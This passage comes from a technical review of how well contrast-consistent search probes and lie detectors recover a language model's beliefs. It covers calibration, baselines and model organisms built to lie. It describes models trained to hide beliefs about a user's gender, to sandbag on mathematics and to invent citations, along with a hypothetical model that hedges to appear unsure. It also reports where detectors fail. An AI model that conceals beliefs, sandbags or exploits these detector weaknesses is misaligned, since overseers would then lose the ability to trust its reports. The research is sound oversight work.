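This is 1 when the answers are balanced, 0.36 when 90% of them are "Yes" and about 0.04 when 99% are. A distractor that was harmless in a balanced dataset could easily account for more of the variation in an unbalanced one.

Canavan and colleagues tested this on GSM8K by varying the proportion of correct solutions in the training set from 0% to 100%. When every solution was correct, CCS and the principal-component method did much worse than with a balanced set, as expected from the arithmetic. But when every solution was incorrect, both methods did about as well as with a balanced set, or better. Canavan and colleagues call this surprising, since the subtraction should remove the truth signal in that case too.

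One possible explanation is that wrong solutions vary more in how plausible they look than correct ones do. Some contain an obvious blunder and others a subtle slip, so the model's confidence would still vary among them after the subtraction. Nobody has tested this, and an auditor could not rely on getting the same result with another task. The researchers also used labels to choose how to read each probe.

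The results were worse for detecting malicious sequences of computer commands, where an auditor would naturally have mostly safe examples. With training sets that were 99% or 100% safe, only a probe trained on labelled comparisons of numbers, and not on command sequences, exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. It reached 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 with Llama 3.1 8B.

Even those figures may overstate how well the probes work. A weaker model had written at least one step in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones, so differences in style could have helped the probes tell the two groups apart.

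Canavan and colleagues suggest rebalancing the training set with a rough classifier, such as the model's own answers, though they note that other weaknesses could undermine this. Using the model's answers would also require the auditor to rely on them, which is a problem if the auditor suspects they are slanted.

### Better baselines than 50%

Since these choices raise scores, a probe should beat a baseline that benefits from the same choices. Roger's baseline was an untrained CCS probe, a random direction with the better reading selected afterwards. On some easy datasets, such probes averaged 75% accuracy. Roger used only datasets on which a labelled probe reached at least 90%, and Burns doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets. He also noted that going from 75% to 95% still removes four fifths of the errors. So CCS does learn something on these datasets, but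 the baseline is well above 50%.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes placing every probe score between a floor and a ceiling. The floor is what simple information already predicts, the ceiling is what the full input could predict, and the gap between them is the headroom. The share of the headroom that a probe recovers is

U = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The same formula can be applied to the TruthfulQA results above, with random probes as the floor and labelled probes, which scored about 98%, as the ceiling. CCS scored 75.9% on single answers with both Llama models, so it recovers 42% of the gap with Llama 2 and 33% with Llama 3. If the floor is 50% instead, it recovers 54% with each model. Scores varied by several points between runs, so the difference between the two models is uncertain, but both random-probe figures are clearly below 54%.

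Garg's baseline for truth probes is a classifier trained with labels on short runs of letters and words from the statements, without any language model. It was near chance on most of the true/false datasets examined, but it was right 97% to 99% of the time on two datasets of number comparisons, where the wording predicts the answer. For example, a statement that begins "Ninety-four is larger than" is usually true. A probe that scores 99% on such data may therefore have learned little beyond the wording.

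This matters for Canavan and colleagues' attempts to combine probes. Their easy labelled questions came from one of the two datasets, so a candidate probe could get a high weight by responding to number words.

A probe that still works on a different kind of statement is less likely to be relying on wording alone. When Garg trained the wording classifier on number comparisons and tested it on Spanish–English translations, its accuracy was 49%. Published probes reached 97% on the same transfer, closing 94% of the gap between the wording classifier and perfect accuracy (U = (0.97 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49) = 0.94). Those probes were trained with labels, so the result shows that activations can contain a signal for truth beyond wording, but not that CCS, which uses no labels, would find it.

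### What an auditor can choose without answers

An auditor can run CCS entirely without labels by choosing the initialization with the lowest loss on held-out questions, averaging over prompts, fixing a middle layer in advance, and using conjunctions to decide which end of the probe's scale means "true". Each of these choices can still lead to the wrong feature. The auditor would need the true answers to identify the best layer or prompt for the task, or to measure how much better the finished probe performs than a random one.

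Balancing a dataset only partly avoids the need for labels. The auditor can ask each question in two opposite forms, such as "Is this program safe?" and "Is this program unsafe?", so that exactly half of the correct answers are "Yes" whether or not the programs are safe. But if nearly all the programs are safe, the form of the question almost determines the correct answer, and a probe could learn the form instead of the truth. The auditor would need more examples of unsafe programs, and finding them takes labels.

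## Whether the probe's output measures confidence

Even if a probe has found the right feature, its output might not measure the model's confidence. The CCS loss treats the probe's outputs as probabilities, but their distance from 0.5 could be a by-product of training rather than a reflection of how sure the model is.

### How the loss treats an undecided model

Suppose a probe reads a model's credences perfectly. If the model's credence in "Yes" is h, the probe gives h to the "Yes" text and 1 − h to the "No" text. The two outputs sum to 1, so the consistency loss is zero and only the confidence loss remains:

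L = min(h, 1 − h)²

| Model's credence in "Yes" | CCS loss of a perfect probe |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 |

A probe that correctly reports that the model is undecided has a loss 25 times as large as one that reports a credence of 90%. Training can lower the loss by moving every output toward 0 or 1, whatever the model's credences are.

Training with labels penalizes exaggerated confidence. Suppose a probe gives the same output p to a group of claims, 70% of which are true. Its average squared error is 0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p², which is lowest at p = 0.7. Exaggerating to p = 1 raises the error from 0.21 to 0.30. The CCS loss doesn't penalize exaggeration this way because it never compares the probe's outputs with whether the claims are true.

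Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) point out in *Truth-value judgment in language models* that the confidence of a linear CCS probe depends only on the overall size of its weights. If one question's "Yes" and "No" texts sit at 1 and −1 along the probe's direction, and another's sit at 0.1 and −0.1, a probe with a weight of 1 gives the two "Yes" texts 0.73 and 0.52. With a weight of 10, it gives them more than 0.999 and 0.73, and with a weight of 50 it gives both more than 0.99. The loss falls with each increase in weight. The second question could therefore come out at 52%, 73% or 99% with the same direction and language model, so an auditor can't correct the probe's credences as they could if CCS exaggerated them all by the same known amount.

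Real data usually stops the weights from growing without limit. Some pairs have both texts on the same side of the boundary, and larger weights would push both outputs toward 1 or both toward 0, which the consistency loss penalizes. The probe's confidence about one question therefore depends on how cleanly the other pairs in the dataset split. To compare several kinds of probe fairly, Schouten and colleagues first rescaled them so that their outputs had the same variance, which meant that the researchers set the level of confidence themselves.

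A CCS probe's averaged answer can still be 0.5 if the activations on the two texts coincide, because the probe then has to give both the same output. The original loss is lowest, at 0.20, when that output is 0.4, and the averaged answer is ½[0.4 + (1 − 0.4)] = 0.5. More generally, the average is 0.5 whenever the two texts lie at the same point along the probe's direction, wherever that point is. If the direction tracks credence, and an unsure model represents "Yes" and "No" alike, 0.5 is the right answer.

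The penalty on doubt still affects which direction training finds. Suppose a model is certain about 70 questions in a set of 100 and represents the two answers alike on the other 30. A direction that tracks the model's credence has an average loss of at least 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.06. A direction that tracks a planted word could bring the loss close to zero if the word splits all 100 pairs cleanly. The more questions the model is unsure about, the easier it is for a distractor to have a lower loss than the direction that tracks credence.

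### Accurate probes with outputs near 0.5

Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, worked out what CCS uses when it classifies a question. The averaged answer is above 0.5 exactly when the "Yes" text gets a higher output than the "No" text. Since σ never reverses the order of two numbers, this is the same as

θ·[φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻)] > 0

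The constant b and the pair's midpoint have dropped out, so the probe's answer depends only on the displacement from the "No" text to the "Yes" text. A probe can therefore be accurate even if all its outputs are near 0.5.

The averaging also hides information that an auditor would want:

| Output for "Yes" text | Output for "No" text | Averaged answer | What the probe did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.55 | Slightly preferred "Yes" |
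| 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.55 | Accepted both answers |
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.55 | Rejected both answers |

The second and third rows are contradictions, so the probe may not be tracking truth on that question at all. An auditor should look at the two outputs separately.

Fry and colleagues found a clear mismatch between confidence and accuracy in UnifiedQA on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions that people had typed into a search engine. CCS's outputs suggested much higher confidence when they trained it on the encoder than on the decoder, but its accuracy was 52.3% on the encoder and 97.8% on the decoder. Random guessing would score about as well as the encoder probe, because they used 400 test questions and reported the better of the two ways to read the probe's outputs as yes or no.

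The encoder probe's confident errors are unlikely to reflect the model's own confidence, because the same model's later activations, in the decoder, held nearly all the right answers. The encoder's activations held most of them too, since a labelled probe reached 88.8% there and the principal-component method 78.0%. CCS had found directions that gave confident outputs but tracked something else. These directions were fairly consistent across runs, with an average cosine similarity of 0.81 (1 would mean identical directions). Confident outputs also tend to go with a low loss, so the label-free rule that Burns and colleagues used to choose between encoder and decoder could easily have picked the wrong one here.

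Fry and colleagues recommend that researchers stop reading CCS outputs as probabilities. They also showed that directions can be found without probabilities, using a loss that only rewards long displacements and penalizes midpoints far from zero. When they tuned the balance between these two terms to imitate CCS, the directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.63 with CCS directions, compared with 0.78 between CCS runs. When they tuned the balance for accuracy, which required labels, their method averaged 75.6% accuracy, compared with 71.1% for CCS.

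Even without probabilities, the probe might still measure confidence. The displacement has a length as well as a sign, and a longer one might mean that the model is surer. If so, an auditor could rank questions by confidence without knowing whether a given length corresponds to 70% or 95%.

### Claims without a factual answer

Canavan and colleagues tested whether such scores separate questions a model can answer from those it can't. Their truth score is the displacement along the probe's direction. They gave Llama 3.1 70B both solutions to GSM8K mathematics problems and normative political claims, for example about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. They had another model rewrite the claims so that nobody could objectively mark them right or wrong. A good measure of confidence would give correct solutions high scores, incorrect solutions low scores, and political claims scores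 in between.

They summarize the result as relative confidence. If G is the set of scores on the mathematics, P is the set of scores on the politics, and μ_G and μ_P are their averages, then

Relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²]

The denominator is the variance of an equal mixture of the two sets, so the formula gives the share of that variance that comes from differences among the mathematics scores. Suppose half of the mathematics solutions score 1 and the other half −1:

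| Scores on the political claims | Relative confidence |
|---|---|
| All 0 | 100% |
| Half 0.5, half −0.5 | 80% |
| Half 1, half −1 | 50% |
| All 2 | 33% |

Every label-free method had a relative confidence below 60%, as did every method trained on easy labelled questions, although some ranked the mathematics solutions with an AUROC above 0.8. If the two sets have the same average score, a relative confidence of 60% means the political scores are spread about 82% as widely as the mathematics scores. The methods therefore gave nearly as extreme scores to claims with no factual answer as to arithmetic.

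The last row of the table shows why this is not clear evidence against CCS. A probe that recognized political text and gave all of it the same high score would do worse than one that sorted the political claims into true and false. CCS did partly separate the examples by dataset, and Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that the contrast between mathematics and politics was unrealistically large. The prompting method that repeatedly shows the model its own earlier labels showed overconfidence more clearly, because it ranked the solutions well but also gave the political claims widely spread scores.

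A probe trained with labels, including a target of 0.5 for every political claim, performed well on both parts of the test. The activations therefore contain a direction along which political claims fall in the middle, but the label-free methods did not find it.

A confident score on a political claim is also not necessarily a mistake. A model may have picked up a consistent leaning from its training text, and a probe that detected this leaning would be measuring a real property of the model. Factual questions whose answers the model could not have learned would make a fairer test.

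### Statements about things that don't exist

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) wrote statements of this kind for *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, using made-up cities, countries, medicines, diseases and words. One example is "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They count a statement as neither true nor false for a model if what the model learned in training supports neither the statement nor its negation strongly enough.

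Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters, using three kinds of probe trained on labelled true and false statements. They also let these probes abstain by applying conformal prediction, which uses further labelled examples to turn each score into a set of plausible labels that contains the right one at a specified rate. If the set contained both "true" and "false", or neither of them, they counted the answer as "neither".

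A probe can evidently produce a large output without the model having a belief about the statement. The probes often classed statements about invented things as confidently true or false. In a case study, they also classed words such as "the" and "city" this way, before the sentence contained a claim.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad combined three separate probes, one each for "true", "false" and "neither", and found that they did much better together. By their measure, the directions for "true" and "false" spanned about 1.9 dimensions, whereas exact opposites would span one. CCS allows for only one dimension. Its loss penalizes a probe for giving low outputs to both "Yes" and "No", which might be the natural way for a probe to show that a model has no grounds for either answer.

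The experiment did not include CCS, and all its probes used labels. The probe for "neither" may also have learned to detect unfamiliar names instead of a lack of belief, since only those statements contained invented names. Any city lies in only one country, so someone who had never heard of Staakess or Marbate could reasonably be confident that the claim was false and its negation true, giving the claim a probability of perhaps 2% instead of 50%. A better test would ask which of two invented cities is further north, because ignorance would then imply even odds.

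Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad raise a more basic difficulty with outputs near 0.5, which may mean either that the model is unsure or that the probe can't tell true from false. A probe that had failed to find the hedging model's credence might output 0.5, which an auditor could mistake for confirmation of the hedge. The auditor could guard against this by applying the same probe to programs with obvious security holes. If its output stays near 0.5 on those too, its 0.5 on the suspect program is not evidence that the model is unsure.

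### Predicting the model's own disagreement

Semantic entropy probes, introduced in 2024, are label-free probes that don't need contrast pairs. They learn to predict how much a model's answers vary when it answers the same question several times. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (Hager, Zeng and Andrews, 2026) describes the method as a way of creating labelled data from unlabelled text. The labels measure how much the model's answers vary, not whether they are correct.

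To compute semantic entropy, researchers sample several answers and group those that mean the same thing. Usually a second model does the grouping, putting two answers together if each implies the other. If p_c is the share of answers in group c, then

SE = −Σ p_c log p_c

Using natural logarithms, the entropy is 0 when five answers all agree, 0.50 when four agree and one differs, and 1.61 when all five differ. Sampling and grouping answers for every question is slow, but a probe can estimate the entropy from a single pass through the model. Hager and colleagues note that such probes pick up a useful signal immediately after the question, before the model begins to answer.

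Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *The Confidence Manifold* that probes trained on semantic entropy failed to separate wrong answers from right ones. They give no score for these probes, but they do give scores for semantic entropy itself on TruthfulQA, the benchmark of popular misconceptions:

| Model | Semantic entropy (AUROC) | CCS (AUROC) | Labelled probe (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
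| GPT-2 Medium | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

In their closer analysis, the average entropy was 0.060 for correct answers and 0.115 for incorrect ones. Both are near the bottom of the scale, so the answers mostly agreed with each other whether or not they were right. Because the entropy hardly varies, a probe trained to predict it has little to learn from.

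This is a serious failing in a detector of wrong answers, but Cho and colleagues attribute it to the difference between being uncertain and being incorrect. An auditor who wants to measure the model's confidence shouldn't count it as a failing. A model with 95% credence that a seahorse emoji exists will say so nearly every time, so its semantic entropy will be low even though its answer is wrong. An error detector should have flagged that answer, but a measure of uncertainty should give a low value because the model isn't uncertain.

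The choice of benchmark supports this explanation. Cho and colleagues also asked Qwen2-7B whether its own answers were true and used the probability of "Yes" as a score. The score's AUROC was between 0.93 and 0.95 on three ordinary question sets but only 0.48 on TruthfulQA. Measures taken from a model's output can evidently do well where confidence matches correctness, but they fail on questions chosen to make the two differ.

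For the same reason, the labelled probes' high scores on TruthfulQA don't show whether they measure the model's credence. If the model believes the misconceptions, a probe with an AUROC of 0.94 is tracking something other than the model's credence, as is the probe that returns 2% for the seahorse emoji. If the model represents the misconceptions as false but repeats them because people do, the same 0.94 probe may be reading the model's credence correctly.

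None of this shows that semantic entropy probes measure uncertainty. Showing that would require independent evidence of when a model is unsure, such as its decisions to abstain. The probes are also vulnerable to hedging, because their training labels come from the model's answers. The unsure model and the hedging model both answer "about 50%" every time, so both would have a semantic entropy of zero. If the auditor required a "yes" or "no", the unsure model's answers should vary. The hedging model would consistently answer "yes" if its hedge was only a trained habit of speech, but a model with something to gain from seeming unsure could vary its answers on purpose.

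An auditor could instead train the probe on questions where the model has no reason to hedge, then apply it to the security question. This assumes that the activations represent uncertainty the same way in both settings. The probe must also work on the model's own replies, and good results on prepared answers don't guarantee that it will. Cho and colleagues' method, which uses labels, reached an AUROC of 0.957 on a multiple-choice test when they supplied the answers, but only 0.688 when Qwen2-7B generated them.

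### Calibration learned from easier questions

Probes trained with labels can be well calibrated on the kind of question they were trained on. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) compared such probes with the stated probabilities of two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three sets of questions. GPT-J's probabilities were reasonably calibrated on science exam questions but poorly on the other two sets, while the probes were well calibrated on all three. Liu and colleagues conclude that better calibration explains much of the probes' advantage in accuracy.

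They also found that when the probe and the output disagreed, at least one of them was usually uncertain. Cases where the probe was confidently right and the output confidently wrong were common only in a set of true and false statements written by crowdworkers, where the probes also made many errors. A disagreement between a probe and a model's answer is therefore weak evidence that the model is concealing something, at least in models of that generation. An auditor would also need to check that both were confident.

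These probes were calibrated because they had labels for the same kind of question, which the auditor lacks. Hager and colleagues tested what happens when the only labels are for easy questions. They trained probes on about 1,000 science and common-sense questions that their models answered correctly more than 90% of the time, then applied them to GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. Llama 3.1 8B got 24.7% of these right. One probe read the model's activations before the answer. Its confidence differed from the model's accuracy by an average of 73 percentage points, so the probe, trained on few wrong answers, must have been close to certain nearly every time.

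Their remedy is to deliberately make the model fail, either with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the model, or with what they call unlearning, which trains it to do worse on some of the easy questions. They train the probe on the impaired model and use it on the original one. Without using hard questions, they choose the amount of impairment that makes the probe's outputs vary most on easy ones. With dropout, the gap fell from 73 points to 28 for the probe that read activations before the answer, and from 55 to 18 for one that read them afterwards.

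A probe that always output 0.5 would have done nearly as well, with a gap of 25 points, which is smaller than 28. Hager and colleagues' main measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), and always outputting 0.5 gives a Brier score of 0.25. Only one of the 18 combinations of model, training method and probe position they tried on GPQA beat that, with 0.227. In that case dropout made the probe worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones, lowering its AUROC from 0.685 to 0.624. Much of the improvement in calibration thus came from making the probe less sure of everything. On easy questions this sometimes widened the gap, which rose from 5 points to 20 for the same probe.

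Changing the kind of question can worsen a probe's performance even more than changing the difficulty. Cho and colleagues trained labelled probes on TruthfulQA and applied them to HaluEval, which tests whether answers agree with a given passage. The AUROCs were between 0.18 and 0.47, so the probes tended to rank wrong answers above right ones. A new probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99, along a direction almost perpendicular to the TruthfulQA one. Rescaling, which can correct overconfident outputs, can't fix a probe whose high outputs have come to mean "false".

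### The same claim in a different context

A credence should change when a model receives relevant evidence and stay much the same when it receives irrelevant text. Schouten and colleagues tested whether probe outputs do both. One of their datasets pairs school science questions with supporting facts. A question might ask when New York has its shortest period of daylight, with the facts that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December falls in its winter. These facts support the answer "December" and contradict "June".

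They compared each probe's output for an answer with and without the relevant facts. Then they replaced those facts with random characters, or with facts irrelevant to the question, and divided the change this text produced by the change the relevant facts had produced. A ratio of 0 is ideal, and a ratio of 1 means that irrelevant text changed the probe's output as much as the relevant facts did. The results below are for Llama 2 7B. The label-free probe is related to CCS and treats the two texts in a pair as mirror images.

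| Probe | Facts in training texts | Output without facts | Output with supporting facts | Output with contradicting facts | Ratio for random characters | Ratio for irrelevant facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled | No | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.24 | 1.04 | 0.90 |
| Label-free | No | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.04 | 1.22 |
| Labelled | Yes | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Label-free | Yes | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.67 |

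On average, the outputs of all four probes moved in the right direction when the prompt included relevant facts. But for the probes trained on questions alone, a string of random characters changed the output about as much as evidence did. The ratio of these two effects exaggerates the problem for the first label-free probe, because that probe hardly responded to evidence. For the labelled probe, the ratio implies that random characters shift the output enough to matter. An auditor who saw a probe's output rise from 0.5 to 0.7 between two prompts could not assume that the model had become more confident.

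The directions seem to play a part in the model's reasoning. When Schouten and colleagues shifted the activations on a supporting fact toward "false", the probe's output for the answer that followed from it dropped by up to about ten percentage points. They also compared a model before and after training to follow instructions. In the later layers, the probe's outputs for the trained version depended more on whether the prompt called a fact correct or incorrect. They think this suggests that such models are more inclined to represent earlier assertions as true, even when their own evaluation disagrees. If a user remarks that a program has already passed a security review, the probe's output may reflect the remark whether or not the model would otherwise have believed it.

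Long conversations can reverse a probe's output. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that, in simulated conversations, models can represent a claim as factual at the beginning and non-factual by the end, or vice versa. The changes mostly affect claims relevant to the conversation, while representations of general knowledge largely stay the same. Testing a probe on general knowledge can therefore miss the problem. For example, a probe could correctly classify whether elephants are mammals throughout a conversation about a program, but still reverse its output on whether the program is safe.

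Such a reversal could mean that the model's confidence has changed, or that the direction tracks what counts as true within the conversation. The difference matters to an auditor because the later reading would show the confidence behind the model's behaviour only in the first case. Asking the same question in a new conversation would show how much the reading depends on what came before, but not which of the two readings reflects the confidence the model would act on if it had to decide whether to run the program.

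## Tests on models whose beliefs are known

Researchers can test a probe against a known belief by giving a model that belief, then training or instructing it to say something else. They then check whether the probe's output matches the belief or what the model says. Researchers call a model made for this purpose a model organism. The original CCS experiments used misleading prompts as a crude version of this test, but nobody had established what those models believed.

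### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 models whose answers depended on the name in the prompt. The training answers were correct when the prompt contained the name Alice and followed a systematic error when it contained the name Bob. In addition problems, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he thinks 312 + 245 is 657. He calls a product review positive if it contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive words.

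In the main test, Mallen and colleagues fitted probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied them to the hardest quarter of Bob's. This imitates the situation of an auditor who can check simple cases but not the ones that matter. Each score below is the share of the gap that a probe closed between a floor (AUROC 0.53, from a probe trained on Bob's answers) and a ceiling (0.87, from a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts).

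| Probe | Fitted on Alice's easy questions | Fitted on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled, on contrast pairs | 75% | – |
| Labelled, on the question alone | 68% | – |
| CCS | 54% | 15% |
| Top principal component | 54% | 36% |

CCS reached an AUROC of about 0.71 when fitted on easy questions and 0.58 when fitted on all questions. The second figure matters more to the case for doing without labels, because a label-free method is meant to train on questions nobody can check. Mallen and colleagues conclude that these methods do not benefit directly from being unsupervised. CCS may score lower when fitted on all questions because the full set includes Bob's prompts. Bob's answer takes opposite values on the two halves of a contrast pair, as Alice's opinion did in the planted-feature experiments, so it gives CCS a second consistent feature to find. The results in both columns also depend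 on correct labels, which were used to decide which end of each label-free probe means "true".

The label-free probes were also sensitive to wording. On Mistral 7B, CCS closed 67% of the gap when every question had the same format. With a mixture of ten or more formats, it closed none, while the labelled probe on contrast pairs fell only from 87% to 83%. Ending every prompt with "Is the statement factually correct?" brought CCS back up to 52%.

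CCS rarely switched from the truth to Bob's answers. A CCS probe that worked on Alice's questions therefore usually worked on Bob's too, which is what an auditor would want. Labelled probes were less predictable, and in later layers they sometimes followed the answer the model was about to output. A probe trained with labels could still read the correct answers from Bob's prompts almost as well as from Alice's (AUROC 0.862 and 0.867).

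Mallen and colleagues also tried flagging suspicious answers without determining what the model believed. They recorded a probe's outputs at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far each new example departed from that pattern. With CCS probes, this method separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.90. It did worse on tasks where the model had barely learned Bob's errors, which suggests that it responded to more than the name Bob.

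It is doubtful that the quirky models were lying, because several prompts ask what Bob thinks, which makes his wrong answer the correct reply. The hedging model's prompts also contain no "Bob" to mark when its answers stop being sincere. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that a model could answer every question using a single mechanism that departs from the truth only on questions nobody can check.

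### Thirty-one models told to lie

Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested lie detectors on models that make false statements on their own behalf. They started with 31 models with publicly available weights and between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. For each model, they kept the trivia questions it answered correctly under a neutral prompt, taking this as evidence that it believed the answer. They asked each of these questions under two system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation), one encouraging honesty and the other encouraging a lie through pressure, role-play or a direct order. Half of the prompts that encouraged lying also included an instruction to maintain the lie if challenged.

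They compared four detectors:

- The Apollo probe, adapted from earlier work, learns from activations recorded while a model recites simple facts under instructions to be honest or deceptive. Its score for a reply is the average over the reply's tokens.
- The Did-You-Lie probe, a new method, reads the activations at the model's "yes" or "no" when asked whether it lied in its last message.
- The unrelated-questions classifier uses log-probabilities instead of activations. It asks 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the suspected lie, and learns how a model's leaning toward "yes" on each one changes after lying.
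- The judge is another language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the transcript, including the written reasoning, and rates how sure it is that the model lied.

The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest replies it does not flag. Random guessing scores 0.5. On these prompted lies, all four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71.

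Prompted lies are a weak test of belief, though, because the prompt may change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. Cooney and colleagues accept that some of their role-play prompts may also have changed the model's beliefs, and they use the prompted lies mainly to compare detectors with one another.

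### Earlier models trained to lie

Training a model to say something false doesn't show what it believes either. A model trained to say that the sky is green may still believe that it is blue, may have come to believe that it is green, or may say so by reflex. Smith and colleagues compare the last case to an opossum playing dead, which deceives a predator without having any beliefs about what the predator thinks.

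Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of publicly available model organisms and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs assigned to them. The developers of three families had checked only that their models behaved as intended. One of these teams said its models, which underperform on tests unless given a password, "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging" (deliberately doing badly).

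The strongest case was a family of models trained to act as if every user were a woman, or every user a man, while denying any knowledge of the user's gender. Cooney and colleagues gave these models new tasks in which gender mattered but nobody asked about it. One model trained to assume the user was female assumed the user was male 23% of the time. A later model trained to assume the user was male assumed this only 49% of the time.

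Many of the earlier model organisms were built on Llama 3.3 70B, whose reports about itself are unreliable. One version, trained to pursue a hidden objective, answered "yes" when asked whether it had a hidden objective and "no" when asked whether it had a secret one. It also falsely claimed to have a secret objective to take over the world. The ordinary Llama model claimed to have four behaviours it had never been trained to show, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, while two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%.

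A model can misreport a belief it holds, so these contradictions do not prove that the beliefs were missing. But if a probe fails on such a model, nobody can tell whether the probe missed the belief or there was none to find. A success is just as hard to interpret, since the probe may have detected some other trace of the training.

### Thirteen models with verified beliefs

To avoid this problem, Cooney and colleagues trained model organisms that write out their reasoning before replying. They trained each of seven hidden behaviours into both Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. One of the fourteen resulting models did not lie consistently, which left thirteen. Two of the behaviours depend on a fixed belief about the user's gender. A third is making deliberate mistakes on mathematics questions in English but not in other languages, and a fourth is inventing citations on AI safety.

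The researchers wrote instructions describing each behaviour and recorded the original model's responses to about 2,000 questions as it followed these instructions. A second model tidied up the responses. The researchers then trained the organism on them with the instructions removed. When a trained organism is asked whether it knows the user's gender, it reasons that the user is female and that it should deny knowing this, then replies that it has no information.

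In the detector tests, Cooney and colleagues kept only responses whose reasoning showed clear signs of the belief. But the organisms had learned from written reasoning, so they might have been reciting it without holding the belief. The researchers therefore looked for the belief in unfamiliar tasks, such as translating "I went to the bakery" into French, where the form of the verb depends on the speaker's gender. The gender organisms acted on the assigned belief in 60% of such cases when built on Qwen 3.5 and 78% when built on Qwen 3.6. The mathematics organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new problems. These figures could be below 100% even if the organisms held the belief, because a model can often complete the task without drawing on it.

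The detectors did much worse on these organisms than on prompted lies. The figures are medians:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Part of the collapse comes from the threshold, which Cooney and colleagues set so that each detector would flag 1% of ordinary replies. If lies score higher than honest replies but both fall below the threshold, the detector catches no lies and clears every honest reply, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5. The Apollo probe still ranked lies above honest replies more often than not, with an AUROC of 0.75. An auditor couldn't easily use this ranking, because finding a better threshold requires examples of the lies in question.

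Two of the detectors failed even when the model had not been trained to lie. When the researchers gave the original Qwen 3.5 model the gender instructions as a prompt, the Apollo probe and the unrelated questions scored at chance (0.50 and 0.51). They had failed to generalize from lies about trivia to this kind of concealment. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted model, so its lower score on the trained model is probably an effect of training.

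The judge reached 0.82 on the trained organisms, well above the other detectors. But it read the same written reasoning that the researchers had used to confirm the beliefs, so their selection kept the cases the judge could most easily catch. The judge would have much less evidence if a model concealed its belief without writing it down.

### What the failures imply for label-free probes

The three detectors in the table all learned from labels marking which replies were lies or came with instructions to deceive. A lack of labels therefore can't explain why they failed, and their failure doesn't show that CCS would fail too.

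Lie detectors trained with labels depend heavily on the particular lies in their training data. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma 2 9B. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions used in training accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance. The best all-round probe averaged an AUROC of 0.72 across ten datasets, and choosing the best probe for each dataset afterwards raised this to 0.80. Yet probes trained with labels from the dataset they were tested on scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations evidently contained information that separated deceptive from honest replies in each dataset, but either that information differed between datasets or the probes did not capture the part they shared.

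A CCS probe has no examples of lying to overfit to. It estimates whether the model believes a claim, and the auditor then compares this estimate with what the model said. Tests on the quirky models give some evidence that a CCS probe would hold up better when a model's answers change. However, it recovered less than labelled probes did in these tests, and much less once the training data included everything.

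Cooney and colleagues did not try CCS, but they have released their model organisms, so others could test it on them. The contrast pair might be "Is the user a woman? Yes" and "Is the user a woman? No", with a probe fitted beforehand on general questions. Each gender organism has only one hidden belief of this kind, so asking about it in a hundred ways would still test the probe on one claim. Getting meaningful scores for label-free probes would require many organisms with different beliefs, including pairs with opposite ones.

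### Only detectable lies can become test cases

Cooney and colleagues point out that verifying a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can build test cases only from beliefs that the model reveals in some setting, such as its written reasoning, a translation or another conversation. If a model concealed a belief in every setting, researchers could not confirm that it was doing so, even though it would be the most important case to test.

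This probably makes the available tests too easy. Cooney and colleagues suggest that a belief several methods can detect may also be easier for another method to detect, though nobody has measured how much easier. A high score on verified organisms would then overstate how well a detector works on models that hide their beliefs better. Low scores are more informative, since these detectors failed on models that had spelled out their beliefs a few lines earlier, but some of the labels may still be wrong. Smith and colleagues add that written reasoning is a poor source of labels for silent deception, because any deception the model did not write down is labeled honest.

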